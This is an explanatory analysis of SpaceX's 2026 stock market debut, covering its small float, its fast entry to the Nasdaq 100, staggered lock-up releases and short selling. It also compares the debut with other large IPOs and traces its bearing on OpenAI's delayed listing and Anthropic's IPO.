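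Most analysts still expected a large rise. Of the 41 who covered the shares, 33 recommended buying them and two recommended selling. Their average price target was $255, almost twice the market price, and individual targets ranged from $70 to $800. In early August Axios had reported an average of $293. The two averages come from different data services and may cover different analysts, but targets seem to have fallen even though both sets of results beat forecasts.

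SpaceX's market capitalisation was slightly higher on December 4 than at the offer price, although each share was worth less. At $132.01 each, its 13.58 billion shares were worth $1.79 trillion, compared with about $1.78 trillion for the 13.16 billion shares outstanding after the IPO. The company had grown partly by issuing new shares, so comparing its total value in June and December would hide the small loss that IPO buyers had made.

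## Did limited supply lift the price and insider selling lower it?

The small supply of tradable shares probably made SpaceX's price rise faster in June and fall faster in July. But insider selling cannot have caused the fall below $135, because the lock-up barred almost all insiders from selling until August 6. On that day another 911.5 million shares became available for sale, and the price rose 6.1%.

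Fear of insider selling may have lowered the price more than the selling itself did. Investors had known since June how shares would be released for sale, and some sold early or put off buying. The price mostly recovered once the releases began. It rose 59% between August 5 and October 6, while the number of shares that holders were free to sell quadrupled.

### How a small float moves the price

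SpaceX sold 638.9 million shares in the IPO, about 4.9% of the total. At the opening price of $150, those shares were worth about $96 billion and the whole company $1.97 trillion.

Suppose investors want to buy another $10 billion of shares at that price, or about 67 million shares:

1. They can buy only from people who are free to sell. The order equals 10% of the float, but only 0.5% of all SpaceX shares.
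2. Many of those owners want to keep their shares and will sell only at a higher price. Assume that the price has to rise 1% to draw out each 1% of the available shares.
3. The price then rises by about 10%, to $165. If every SpaceX share had been available, it would have risen by less than a dollar.
4. Market capitalisation applies the new price to every share, including those under lock-up. The $10 billion of buying therefore adds about $200 billion to the company's value.

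The 1% in step 2 is an assumption, and nobody has published a measurement of it for SpaceX. But the example shows how modest buying could raise the company's market value by far more than the buyers spend.

On June 17, the day after the shares' highest close, 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026) argued that scarcity had magnified the effect of strong demand. Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026) also said the limited supply had probably supported the shares during their debut.

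By the same arithmetic, if owners of the float want to sell $10 billion of shares and buyers are equally reluctant, the price falls by about 10%. A small float helps to explain why SpaceX's price moved so much, but not why it rose one month and fell the next. The float was the same size on August 5, when the shares closed at $108.27, as at their peak on June 16, but investors wanted them less.

Limited supply could still have raised the price in the first days. People who thought the shares were too expensive could profit from that view only by selling, and most existing owners could neither sell their shares nor lend them to short sellers. Optimists therefore had more influence on the price than they would have had with an ordinary share.

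### How SpaceX entered the Nasdaq 100 so soon

Index funds added to demand for the small float, because they have to buy the companies in their index whatever the price.

Nasdaq changed its index entry rules shortly before the IPO. Reuters had reported in March that SpaceX wanted early entry to the index as a condition of listing on the exchange. A company must usually trade for at least three full calendar months before it can join. The rules that took effect on May 1 include an exception, called Fast Entry, for a newly listed company whose full market capitalisation would rank among the 40 largest in the index (Nasdaq, 2026). Nasdaq checks the ranking at the end of the company's seventh trading day, announces the addition after the tenth and normally makes it after the fifteenth. SpaceX reached those days on June 23, June 26 and July 6, and joined the index on July 7.

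Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that a company have a float of at least 10%. SpaceX would not have met that requirement even if Nasdaq had counted only its Class A shares, which had a float of 8.6%.

Some investors objected to these changes when Nasdaq asked for comments in February. Nasdaq (2026) summarized their concerns that a shorter wait would leave the market less time to find a sensible price, and that index funds could end up buying unproven or overvalued shares.

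### SpaceX's weight in the index

A company's weight in an index determines how much of its stock index funds must buy. Press estimates of SpaceX's weight in the Nasdaq 100 ranged from about 1% to as much as 6%. Some reports described Nasdaq's rule as limiting that weight, while others described it as tripling it. Both descriptions are correct because they use different baselines.

Nasdaq uses a company's full market capitalisation to decide whether it is large enough to enter. For the weight, it multiplies the share price by the smaller of two numbers:

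- the total number of shares in the listed class
- three times the number of free-floating shares

SpaceX had about 7.46 billion Class A shares, and three times its float was 1.92 billion, so Nasdaq used the smaller number. At the July 6 close of about $160, Nasdaq therefore treated SpaceX as a $307 billion company, although its full value was $2.1 trillion. Nasdaq then set SpaceX's starting weight between those of the companies ranked just above and just below it on this measure.

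SpaceX's weight was therefore about a seventh of what its full size would have implied, but three times what its float alone would have. This supports the estimates near 1%. Nasdaq's *NDX Consultation February 2026* (2026) had proposed a multiple of five instead of three, which would have made the weight higher. At $160 a share, SpaceX would then have counted as a company worth about $511 billion.

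### Why the shares fell after joining

Forced buying by index funds did not hold the price up. By July 15 the shares had fallen about 16% from their last close before joining the index, and 9.5% from their close on the day they joined.

The likely reason, which David Brown gave, is that investors already knew the funds would have to buy. Index funds try to match their index from the moment a new company enters it, so they do most of their buying around the close of the day before. Other traders can buy earlier and sell to the funds then. After the funds have bought, that demand disappears, and traders still holding extra shares have a reason to sell.

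SpaceX's price followed this pattern quite closely. Under the Fast Entry timetable, Nasdaq was due to announce the addition after trading on Friday, June 26. The shares rose about 11% over the next two trading days, to $170.86. They then fell 7.8% on July 1 and 6.8% on July 7, their first day in the index. Other news also affected the shares, including the rise in bond yields on July 1, so the pattern is only suggestive.

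SpaceX may have gone through a smaller version of this in June. The CRSP US Total Market Index, which some of Vanguard's largest funds track, added the company after its fifth trading day, Thursday, June 18. The shares fell 16.4% on the next trading day. But funds tracking the index gave SpaceX a weight of only about 0.1%, so the end of their buying probably caused little of the fall.

Funds that track the S&P 500 added no demand for SpaceX shares because the company was not eligible for the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its rule that a company must be profitable and have traded for a year, and SpaceX met neither condition.

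### The charge of manufactured scarcity

Critics thought SpaceX had limited the float to push up the price. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, called it "manufactured scarcity". He expected index funds to need to buy another $30 billion to $50 billion of shares. At $160 each, that would have been 190 million to 310 million shares, or 29% to 49% of the float. Eric Gardner, a contributor to the news organisation More Perfect Union, argued that the arrangement would transfer wealth from ordinary savers to insiders, because retirement funds would have to buy at an inflated price.

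Rodney Comegys, chief investment officer at Vanguard Capital Management, replied that even enormous new companies enter broad indexes at very small weights. A saver with $50,000 in a fund covering the whole American market would have held about $57 of SpaceX, and would lose less than $30 if the shares fell by half.

His reply is convincing about the harm to each saver, but it does not settle whether index funds lifted the price, because many funds buying at once can take up a large share of the float even if the stock is a tiny part of each fund.

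The weighting method matters more. If an index weights companies by float, its funds buy the same fraction of every company's tradable shares, so a small float does not make their buying unusually heavy. Funds that own 2% of the float of Apple and Microsoft would also buy 2% of SpaceX's. With Nasdaq's multiple of three, they would need roughly 6%. The critics' argument is sound for the Nasdaq 100 but much weaker for the broad index funds that most savers own. Galloway also assumed SpaceX would make up 4% to 6% of the Nasdaq 100, several times what Nasdaq's method implies, so his estimate of demand was probably far too high.

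The timing does not fit the claim about insiders. They could not sell to index funds in June or July, so the sellers were mostly people who had bought in the IPO or on the exchange. The price was below $115 when the first large group of insiders could sell. SpaceX received $135 a share regardless of later prices. Some insiders could sell at a higher price in October, when the shares reached $171.92, but by then the supply was no longer small.

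### Who could sell, and when

Under the lock-up, some groups of SpaceX's owners had to wait much longer than others to sell. The table combines figures from SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the June 3 version of its prospectus, with the final size of the IPO.

| Owners | Shares | When they may sell |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in the IPO | 0.64 billion | At once |
| Most employees and earlier investors | About 4.7 billion | In stages from August 6 to December 8, 2026 |
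| Several large shareholders | About 1.8 billion | In stages from early 2027 to about August 2027 |
| Elon Musk | 6.4 billion | After June 12, 2027 |

Musk's total includes 350 million shares that he would get by exercising options. He agreed not to sell for 366 days, with no early releases. Some other large investors had also agreed to 366 days when SpaceX first published its plans in May, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). By June their terms had changed. They may sell 20% of the shares covered by the longer lock-up after SpaceX publishes its results for the last quarter of 2026, another 40% in three steps by mid-May 2027, 20% in June, and the last 20% after the second-quarter results.

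Most other holders had a standard lock-up term of 180 days, but SpaceX spread their releases over about four months. Staggered releases are meant to avoid the heavy selling that can follow when a whole lock-up ends on one day. Two of the releases came on the second full trading day after SpaceX published quarterly results, which gave investors a day to react before insiders could sell. The others had fixed dates, and most covered 7% of the group's shares each.

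One release also depended on the share price. Holders could have sold another 455.8 million shares in August if the price had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the offer price, on at least five of the ten trading days up to the first results. The condition would have added supply when demand was strong and held it back when demand was weak. SpaceX shares had closed that high on only four days, all in June, and never came near it in those ten days. The unreleased shares moved to the last release, raising it from 328.4 million shares to 797.6 million.

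Musk's shares are by far the largest block. Fortune (2026) wrote that they give the price some stability for a year and then all unlock "in one shot". But US securities rules would still limit how fast he could sell. In any three months, a person who controls a company can normally sell no more than 1% of the listed class or one average week's trading volume, whichever is larger. At the early-December pace of about 94 million shares a day, a week's volume would be about 470 million shares, or 7% of his holding. He has a right to ask SpaceX to register his shares with the regulator, which would let him sell more.

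### Advance selling and short sellers

The prospectus warned that the shares could fall if insiders sold, or if investors thought they might. An investor who expects the price to drop on August 6 has no reason to wait until then to sell. If enough investors sell in July, the price falls before any insider has sold a share.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought the shares had fallen in anticipation of the release. He told Roytburg (2026), in *How SpaceX’s most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally*, that they had dropped almost every day for three or four weeks, from around $152 on July 9 towards $110. The shares fell below $135 during those weeks.

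David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, said many investors, including his own firm, were unwilling to buy because of the company's fundamentals and an "overhang" of locked-up shares that would last until December. Advisor Perspectives (2026) published his comment on August 5, the day of the lowest close. Investors who kept waiting missed a gain, as the shares rose by a third before the end of the month.

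Short sellers added to the pressure on the price. Short interest, the number of shares that short sellers have borrowed and sold but not yet bought back, was a record 32% of the float in late July, according to *SpaceX Stock Rallies After Macquarie Reiterates Outperform Rating Following Recent Dip* (Raghunath, 2026). That would be about 204 million shares, worth $25 billion at the time.

This figure may be unreliable. It comes from a company that sells investment software, and the same article gives a low of $104.88 for the shares, $15 below their lowest close up to then. The direction is more certain, since Axios cited a Bloomberg report of July 31 that short sellers were rushing to bet against the shares ahead of the release.

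Heavy short selling also means that a shortage of shares was no longer holding up the price by late July. If short sellers could borrow 200 million shares from a float of 639 million, investors who thought SpaceX too expensive were able to bet against it.

Advance selling does not explain every price move in those weeks. The shares rose nearly 16% on August 3 and 4, just before the share release, when fear of it should have been greatest. Investors apparently cared more about the coming results on those days.

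### The first release, August 6

On Thursday, August 6, the number of shares that holders could sell rose from 638.9 million to as many as 1.55 billion. The 911.5 million newly sellable shares were 7% of all SpaceX shares, 12% of its Class A shares and 20% of the shares under the 180-day lock-up. Roytburg wrote that they were about 20% of the company, but that percentage applies to the locked-up shares.

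Many people expected the price to fall. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Axios that a small further dip was quite possible because the release was so large compared with the float. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, thought many employees and early investors would have to sell because they had pledged their shares to pay for homes and other purchases. Patrick Corrigan, a law professor at Notre Dame, expected the price to become more volatile, according to The New York Times' *SpaceX's bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*.

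The shares rose 6.1% to close at $114.92 even as insiders got a chance to sell, according to KIRO 7's *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026).

Short sellers can produce this result because they have to buy shares back to collect their profit. The day of the release is a natural time to buy, since the event they were betting on has arrived and many shares should be for sale. Ritter had said beforehand that this buying would support the price.

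Suppose insiders sold a tenth of the released shares that day, about 91 million. Suppose also that short sellers wanted to buy back a quarter of their 204 million shares, or 51 million, and that funds that had been waiting wanted to buy another 50 million. Buyers would then want 101 million shares, 10 million more than insiders were selling, and the price would rise despite the heavy insider selling.

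Large funds had a reason to wait. Ivan Feinseth, chief investment officer at the research firm Tigress Financial Partners, told Roytburg that a fund buying millions of shares on the exchange pushes up the price it pays, so it may prefer to buy a block from a big seller. Roytburg reported one such trade at 9:30 that morning, when about 7 million shares changed hands at about $107 each, or roughly $750 million in all. The seller accepted about 1% less than the previous day's close.

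Insiders were probably also less eager to sell than Kedrosky expected. A former SpaceX employee told Roytburg that the company had bought back shares from staff about twice a year for the past decade, so many of them had already raised some cash. He knew of no plan for a mass sale. But he also said that demand from outside investors had been heavy and that the company often let employees sell only a small percentage of their holdings. Some employees may therefore have been waiting years to sell more.

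Small gains gave recent investors another reason to hold on. SpaceX's merger with xAI in February had valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, or roughly $100 a share based on the pre-IPO share count. At $108, someone who had invested at that valuation had gained only about 8%. Long-serving employees had much larger gains and could sell at a profit at almost any price.

SpaceX's directors and top executives could not sell shares on August 6. The release excluded "affiliates", people and companies with some control over SpaceX, who could not start selling until September. The calm that day is therefore weak evidence of what the company's leaders thought of the price.

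### The later releases

Later releases had no consistent effect on the price. The table combines Webull's (2026) calendar dates for the schedule with the release sizes from the prospectus. Where a release fell between two known prices, the last column gives both. The totals start from the 638.9 million shares sold in the IPO and leave out the shares that SpaceX issued to buy Cursor.

| Date | Released, up to | Total free to sell, up to | Share price |
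|---|---|---|---|
| August 6 | 911.5 million | 1.55 billion | +6.1% on the day, to $114.92 |
| August 20 | 319.0 million | 1.87 billion | $114.92 on August 6, $143.69 on August 31 |
| September 9–10 | 378.1 million | 2.25 billion | $143.69 on August 31, $148.36 on September 23 |
| September 24 | 328.4 million | 2.58 billion | $148.36 on September 23, $150.86 on September 30 |
| October 9 | 328.4 million | 2.90 billion | $171.92 on October 6, $147.79 on October 20 |
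| October 22 | 1.3 billion | 4.2 billion | −9.1% on the day, to $144.75 |
| October 24 | 328.4 million | 4.5 billion | $147.49 on October 23, $134.72 on October 30 |
| December 8 | 797.6 million | 5.3 billion | $132.01 on December 4, about $128 on December 7 |

The price rose across each of the August and September releases and fell across each October release. If extra supply were the main influence, the price should have fallen most across the August release, which more than doubled the shares available. No other release increased the total by more than half.

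The October falls have other possible causes. Hedge funds were selling AI shares at the time of the October 9 release. Holders of the shares released on Saturday, October 24 could not sell them on the exchange until Monday, October 26, the day SpaceX announced its $40 billion equipment lease.

October 22 is the best case for a supply effect, because the largest release of shares came that day and could explain the fall in price. *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) reports that investors traded around 197 million shares that day, about twice the usual number. If insiders accounted for all of the extra trading, they sold roughly 100 million shares, or 8% of the number released. But SpaceX also disclosed that day that a committee was evaluating a combination with Tesla, which could have caused the heavy trading instead.

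On both release days that followed quarterly results, the shares moved in the opposite direction from the day before. In August they fell 13.6% on the day after the results and rose 6.1% on the day of the release. In October they rose 7.8% and then fell 9.1%. Investors may have overreacted to the results each time and changed their minds a day later, whether or not insiders were selling. With only two cases, the pattern could also be chance.

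Index funds would have absorbed part of the new supply. Nasdaq adjusts the weights of companies with small floats every quarter, so each release of shares can lead to more buying a few weeks later. In *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock*, Morningstar expected these adjustments to increase SpaceX's index weights significantly. If Nasdaq treated all the released shares as free-floating, the share count it used to set SpaceX's weight could have risen from 1.9 billion in July to as many as 5.6 billion in late September. Funds tracking the Nasdaq 100 would then have needed almost three times as many SpaceX shares.

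### The December 8 release

The last release under the 180-day lock-up, of up to 797.6 million shares, was due after trading closed on Tuesday, December 8, so holders could first sell on the exchange the next day. Eastmoney's *SpaceX将于美东时间周二美股收盘后迎来最多7.976亿股股票解禁* (2026) valued them at about $102.2 billion at Monday's close, which implies a price of about $128 a share, 3% lower than on Friday.

Carter calculated that selling all these shares would take more than eight days of average trading. At the same pace, the August release would have taken nearly ten. Many more shares were already free to sell by December, so that release increased the total by about 18%, compared with 143% in August. Each share sold should therefore have moved the price less.

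Nasdaq was also due to reset its index weights on December 21. By then, three times SpaceX's float would exceed its total number of Class A shares, so the limit on its weight would no longer apply. Index funds would therefore have to buy more shares less than two weeks after the release.

About 7.8 billion shares, most of them Musk's, remain under lock-up into 2027. The Motley Fool's *Elon Musk Can't Sell SpaceX Stock Until June 2027* counted nearly 6 billion shares that other holders could sell before he can sell any. Most of those could already be sold by early December, and about 1.1 billion more were due to be released before his lock-up ends.

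### What usually happens when a lock-up ends

Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-up agreements in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001). Over the three days around the end of a lock-up, shares fell by an average of 1.5% relative to what the wider market would predict. Trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. The falls were larger at companies backed by venture capital firms, because those firms sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders did.

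Share prices fall on average when a lock-up ends, even though the date is known in advance. This is a puzzle for the idea that markets take account of all public information, since the price should have adjusted earlier.

The 6.1% rise in SpaceX shares does not contradict the study. Raghunath put SpaceX's volatility at about 91% a year in July. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of 5.7%, or about 10% over three days. An effect of −1.5% would be too small to detect in a single share this volatile, and Field and Hanka could detect it only by averaging nearly two thousand cases. The 6.1% rise was also close to SpaceX's typical daily move, so it may not need a special explanation such as short sellers buying back shares.

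SpaceX's trading volume fell, contrary to the study's average. Investors traded about 180 million shares a day in the first three weeks and about 94 million in early December, when far more shares were available. Excitement about the listing had raised trading volume much more than the later share releases did.

In *DotCom Mania* (2003), a study of internet shares around the crash of 2000, Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson proposed a larger role for lock-ups. In their model, investors disagree about what a company is worth and pessimists find it hard to sell short, so optimists set the price. When a lock-up ends, insiders can sell, and their more cautious views start to affect the price. Ofek and Richardson found that internet shares did much worse than the market in the long run after their lock-ups ended, with average excess returns as low as −33%. They linked the crash to an unprecedented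 number of lock-ups ending at about the same time.

Their model fits SpaceX's first days of trading well, when the float was tiny and almost every existing owner was locked in, but it fits the later trading less well. The shares lost nearly half their value between their highest and lowest closes, all before the first lock-up release, and on December 4 they were 22% higher than on the day before that release. Short sellers may have brought pessimists' views into the price early, leaving insiders less to correct. The comparison is also incomplete, because Ofek and Richardson measured returns over a long period after lock-ups ended, and SpaceX's largest shareholder cannot sell until June 2027.

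## How unusual was the fall, and what did it mean for other AI listings?

SpaceX's first weeks of trading were worse than those of about nine in ten large American IPOs, although some well-known technology companies fell much further after listing. People involved in OpenAI's discussions said it put off its own IPO partly because of how SpaceX was trading, but they were already leaning towards a delay in June, when SpaceX shares were still above $135. Anthropic went ahead with its IPO in November and raised both the price and the size of the sale shortly beforehand.

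### SpaceX and 955 other IPOs

Barron's, an American financial newspaper, compared SpaceX with 955 companies that had gone public in the US since July 2009 at valuations of $1 billion or more. After 27 trading days, SpaceX was down 23% from its first close, which was worse than 90% of the other companies at the same point. The typical company had gained 0.8%.

The 23% loss matches the close on July 21, the 26th trading day if June 12 counts as the first. By the close on July 22, the 27th day, the loss was 28%. Barron's may have used a price from earlier on July 22.

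Barron's measured from the first close, which leaves out whatever the shares gained on their first day. The two starting points are related as follows:

Return from the offer price = (1 + first-day gain) × (1 + return since the first close) − 1

A big first-day gain makes a later fall look worse because it raises the starting point. SpaceX shares closed their first day 19.2% above the offer price and by July 21 had fallen 23.2% from that close, so buyers at the offer price had lost only 8.5% (1.192 × 0.768 = 0.915). If another company's shares had closed their first day at the offer price and then fallen 8.5%, its IPO buyers would have lost the same percentage, but the company would have ranked higher in the Barron's comparison.

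The first close is still a sensible starting point for most investors, who cannot buy at the offer price. The offer price is better for judging whether a company charged its first shareholders too much.

The ranking also depends on the date. On October 6 SpaceX shares were 7% above their first close, and on December 4 they were 18% below it. The July estimate of SpaceX's volatility, about 91% a year, implies a typical move of 30% over 27 days. That estimate partly reflects the fall itself, so it can't show that the fall was normal, but it suggests that other investors should not draw strong conclusions from a 23% loss.

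### Facebook and the IPOs that did not recover

People who expected SpaceX to recover often pointed to Facebook, which sold its shares at $38 in May 2012. The shares had fallen 48% to $19.69 by August and did not get back above $38 until July 2013, more than 14 months after the IPO, according to the Miami Herald. SpaceX's lowest close was 20% below its offer price, and its shares regained that price within weeks but later fell below it again.

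Facebook is a comforting example in hindsight because its shares recovered. An investor in August 2012 could not have known they would, and other large IPOs turned out differently.

Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, followed six of the largest technology IPOs from Facebook onwards. The other five were the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the taxi app Uber, the data company Snowflake, the electric-vehicle maker Rivian and the chip designer Arm. Six months after their first close, only Arm had risen. The rest were below their first closing prices and had done worse than the S&P 500. Three of the six lost more than half their value within a year.

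Rivian did worst. Within six months it had fallen 77% from its first close, and it had still not recovered three years after listing.

The table shows what $10,000 invested at the first close was worth. The SpaceX figure is for December 4, just under six months after its listing.

| Investment | Value after about six months |
|---|---|
| Rivian | $2,262 |
| SpaceX | $8,202 |
| Average of the six IPOs | $8,942 |
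| S&P 500 over the same periods as the six | $10,685 |

SpaceX has therefore done somewhat worse than the average of these companies, but the average depends heavily on Rivian. The other five gained about 3% on average. The six together took three years to catch up with the index.

Market conditions at the time of an IPO are also a poor guide to how the shares later perform. Thoelcke (2026) points out in *Anthropic Is Going Public Into a Shaky Market* that Visa and Facebook listed in turbulent conditions and rewarded patient shareholders, while Alibaba listed in a calm market and then stalled.

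### OpenAI's delay

Before SpaceX shares began trading, Dina (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, expected their performance to set the benchmark for Anthropic and OpenAI. By early August, Axios thought SpaceX's debut was starting to look like a cautionary tale for both.

OpenAI had hired banks and lawyers for a listing that could come as early as September 2026 and was targeting a valuation of $1 trillion, according to PitchBook (2026), a research firm that tracks private companies. Investors had valued it at $730 billion in its last private funding round.

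On June 25 The New York Times reported that OpenAI was now leaning towards listing in 2027. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX IPO后股价动荡 OpenAI倾向于推迟至明年上市* (2026), the newspaper's sources were three people involved in OpenAI's internal discussions. They said several recent events had persuaded executives to give up their fastest timetable, and that SpaceX's performance since its IPO worried the executives most. OpenAI's advisers had also warned that retail investors might not be very eager for its shares.

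The advisers told OpenAI it could wait until 2027 and list at $1 trillion, or list sooner at a lower valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, refused to accept a valuation below $1 trillion.

This is the most direct evidence that SpaceX's share price affected another company's IPO. But SpaceX closed at about $153 on the day of the report, 13% above its offer price. OpenAI's executives were reacting to a fall of about a third from the peak. The shares first dropped below $135 three weeks later, so that drop cannot have caused the change of plan, though it may have made OpenAI more confident in it.

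SpaceX was only one of several reasons OpenAI might delay its IPO. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* also mentions OpenAI's growing losses and concerns about the stock market. OpenAI had shown some reluctance even before SpaceX shares began trading. When it announced its confidential filing with regulators, it said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". By late June it had not set a date or held pre-IPO meetings with investors, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

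The news still hurt investors who had counted on an early listing. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13%. Other software companies had also been waiting for a listing. Brian White, who helps run technology investment banking at Piper Sandler, told Morningstar that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to go public before others could follow.

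In September Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO and gave a different reason for waiting. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of moving too fast and irresponsibly.

Garfinkle wondered whether it was easier to talk about future catastrophes than present concerns. SpaceX shares had recovered to around $150 by then, so their price was a weaker reason to wait than it had been in June. But a chief executive has little to gain from saying investors might not want his company's shares. Altman's explanation and the June report could both be true.

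By December OpenAI was having difficulty with private investors as well. It had postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) put the amount raised so far at about $11 billion and OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

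### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Unlike SpaceX, the company had first published a price range, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each on November 10 (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later it sold 980 million at $83 each (*Anthropic prices initial public offering*, 2026). The sale was worth $81.3 billion, 26% more than 825 million shares would have been worth at $78.

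| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price range | None | $70 to $78 |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Raised in the main sale | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Planned share for retail investors | About 30% | About 20% |
| Opening price | $150 (+11%) | $111.50 (+34%) |
| First close | $160.95 (+19%) | $97.17 (+17%) |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called Anthropic's IPO a record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion. That figure excludes the extra shares sold under the greenshoe, the banks' option to buy more stock, which brought SpaceX's total to $86.25 billion. Anthropic's banks have a similar option on 147 million shares and would need to buy about 60 million of them for its IPO to exceed that total.

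On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell from $111.50 to about $97 within roughly half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). By the close, investors who bought in the IPO had gained 17%, but those who bought at the open had lost 13%. According to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day, so the gain was not simply the result of a rising market.

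No evidence comparable to the OpenAI report shows that Anthropic or its bankers changed the price, size, float or timing of its IPO because of SpaceX's shares. Anthropic kept to the autumn timetable it had presented in August. Its expected valuation did fall before the roadshow, from about $2 trillion in late September to between $1.26 trillion and $1.4 trillion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says large investors pushed for a valuation closer to $1 trillion after technology shares slumped following the midterm elections.

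SpaceX shares were falling in the same weeks, but so were AI shares generally, and the same worries could have lowered both. Anthropic's valuation then partly recovered. The final price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, based on the share count behind the $1.4 trillion figure.

Parekh reports one rumour involving SpaceX. Anthropic's banks briefly received a draft with a larger sale, of about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, before Anthropic withdrew it and said the pricing details were inaccurate. One theory on Wall Street was that the original numbers looked set to beat SpaceX's record. The rumour concerns the size of SpaceX's IPO rather than its later share price, and Anthropic eventually sold more shares than the draft proposed.

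SpaceX's example may also have been less discouraging by November. Its shares traded at about $138 on the day of Anthropic's debut, slightly above their offer price. If Anthropic had gone public in early August, investors would have compared it with an IPO that had lost a fifth of its value.

### Did investors sell chip shares to buy SpaceX?

Paul Kedrosky, the venture capitalist who expected heavy insider selling in August, was among those who thought the IPO had also hurt other AI shares, according to Axios. They argued that investors had raised cash to buy SpaceX by selling the shares that had risen most that year, particularly those of chipmakers. Kedrosky expected the same to happen "two more times" if Anthropic and OpenAI listed with similarly small floats.

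This could happen in the IPO itself. Buyers paid SpaceX about $86 billion, and some of them probably sold other shares to raise the money. The argument is weaker for trading on the exchange, where a buyer's money goes to a seller who can use it to buy chip shares. SpaceX also spent heavily on AI equipment afterwards, so some of the IPO money probably reached chipmakers as revenue.

If Kedrosky is right, the selling should have been heaviest up to about June 15, when IPO buyers had to pay. Axios says only that chip shares fell sharply after the IPO, and gives no dates. The argument is hard to test without daily prices for the second week of June.

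Later market moves give limited support to the idea that investors sold other technology shares to buy SpaceX. The Nasdaq 100 hardly moved on June 22, the day of SpaceX's worst fall, so there was no sign of much money returning to other technology shares. Micron slumped on June 23, but that was about a week after IPO buyers had paid, the slump had a separate trigger in South Korea, and SpaceX barely rose that day. On July 14 chip shares rose as SpaceX fell, but they rose because of the inflation figures.

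The hedge funds' heavy selling in July fits Kedrosky's account better. But they sold heavily again in October, four months after the IPO, and much of that selling must have had a cause other than making room for SpaceX.

When SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100, funds tracking the index had to sell small amounts of the other members, including chipmakers, to buy its shares. SpaceX's weight was around 1%, so the funds would have sold only about 1% of each existing holding, mostly around July 6. These sales were too small to explain a large fall in chip shares.

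Anthropic's debut was the first chance to test Kedrosky's prediction. Share prices fell that day, but the losses were not concentrated in technology. According to figures published with Phillips's article, the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.5%, while the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies and the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies each fell 2.3%. If investors had mainly been selling chip shares to buy Anthropic, the Nasdaq 100 should have fallen much further than the other two.

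Investors may have sold before the debut, since they had known for months that Anthropic's IPO was coming. There was a sell-off on November 5, two weeks before the debut, but Reuters did not list a need for cash to buy Anthropic among the worries that day. Kedrosky's prediction is therefore possible but unproven for Anthropic, and OpenAI has not yet listed.

### How much SpaceX had in common with the others

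If SpaceX's share price mostly reflected its own problems, it was a poor guide to how investors would treat other AI companies. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, wrote that SpaceX's established rocket business made a direct comparison with Anthropic difficult. Anthropic's value does not depend on Starship, data centres in orbit or a Mars colony.

SpaceX was also much more expensive relative to its sales. It went public at about 92 times its revenue of the previous 12 months, while Anthropic's multiple would be about 40 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How does Anthropic IPO compare to SpaceX earlier this year?* (2026). Both multiples are far above Alphabet's 7.3 and Amazon's 3.5. Anthropic's sales were growing so quickly that its multiple depended heavily on the period used. Parekh calculated a multiple of only 17 at its October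 pace of sales, about $81 billion a year.

Despite the lower multiple, Tom Hulick, chief executive of Strategy Asset Managers, told Reuters before the debut that his firm would not buy at that price and would wait for the shares to fall. Waiting would have worked with SpaceX, whose shares traded below $135 for several weeks in the summer.

The case for treating SpaceX separately is strongest for June, when its shares fell largely on their own, and weaker for the autumn, when investors sold many kinds of AI shares.

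SpaceX and Anthropic also depend on each other financially. Anthropic's rent for the Colossus data centres makes up about half of SpaceX's AI revenue and equals about 22% of Anthropic's own third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. If demand for Claude fell, SpaceX might have to find another customer for a very large number of chips. OpenAI has no such contract among the deals SpaceX has announced, but it relies on the same investors being willing to put money into AI companies that still lose money.
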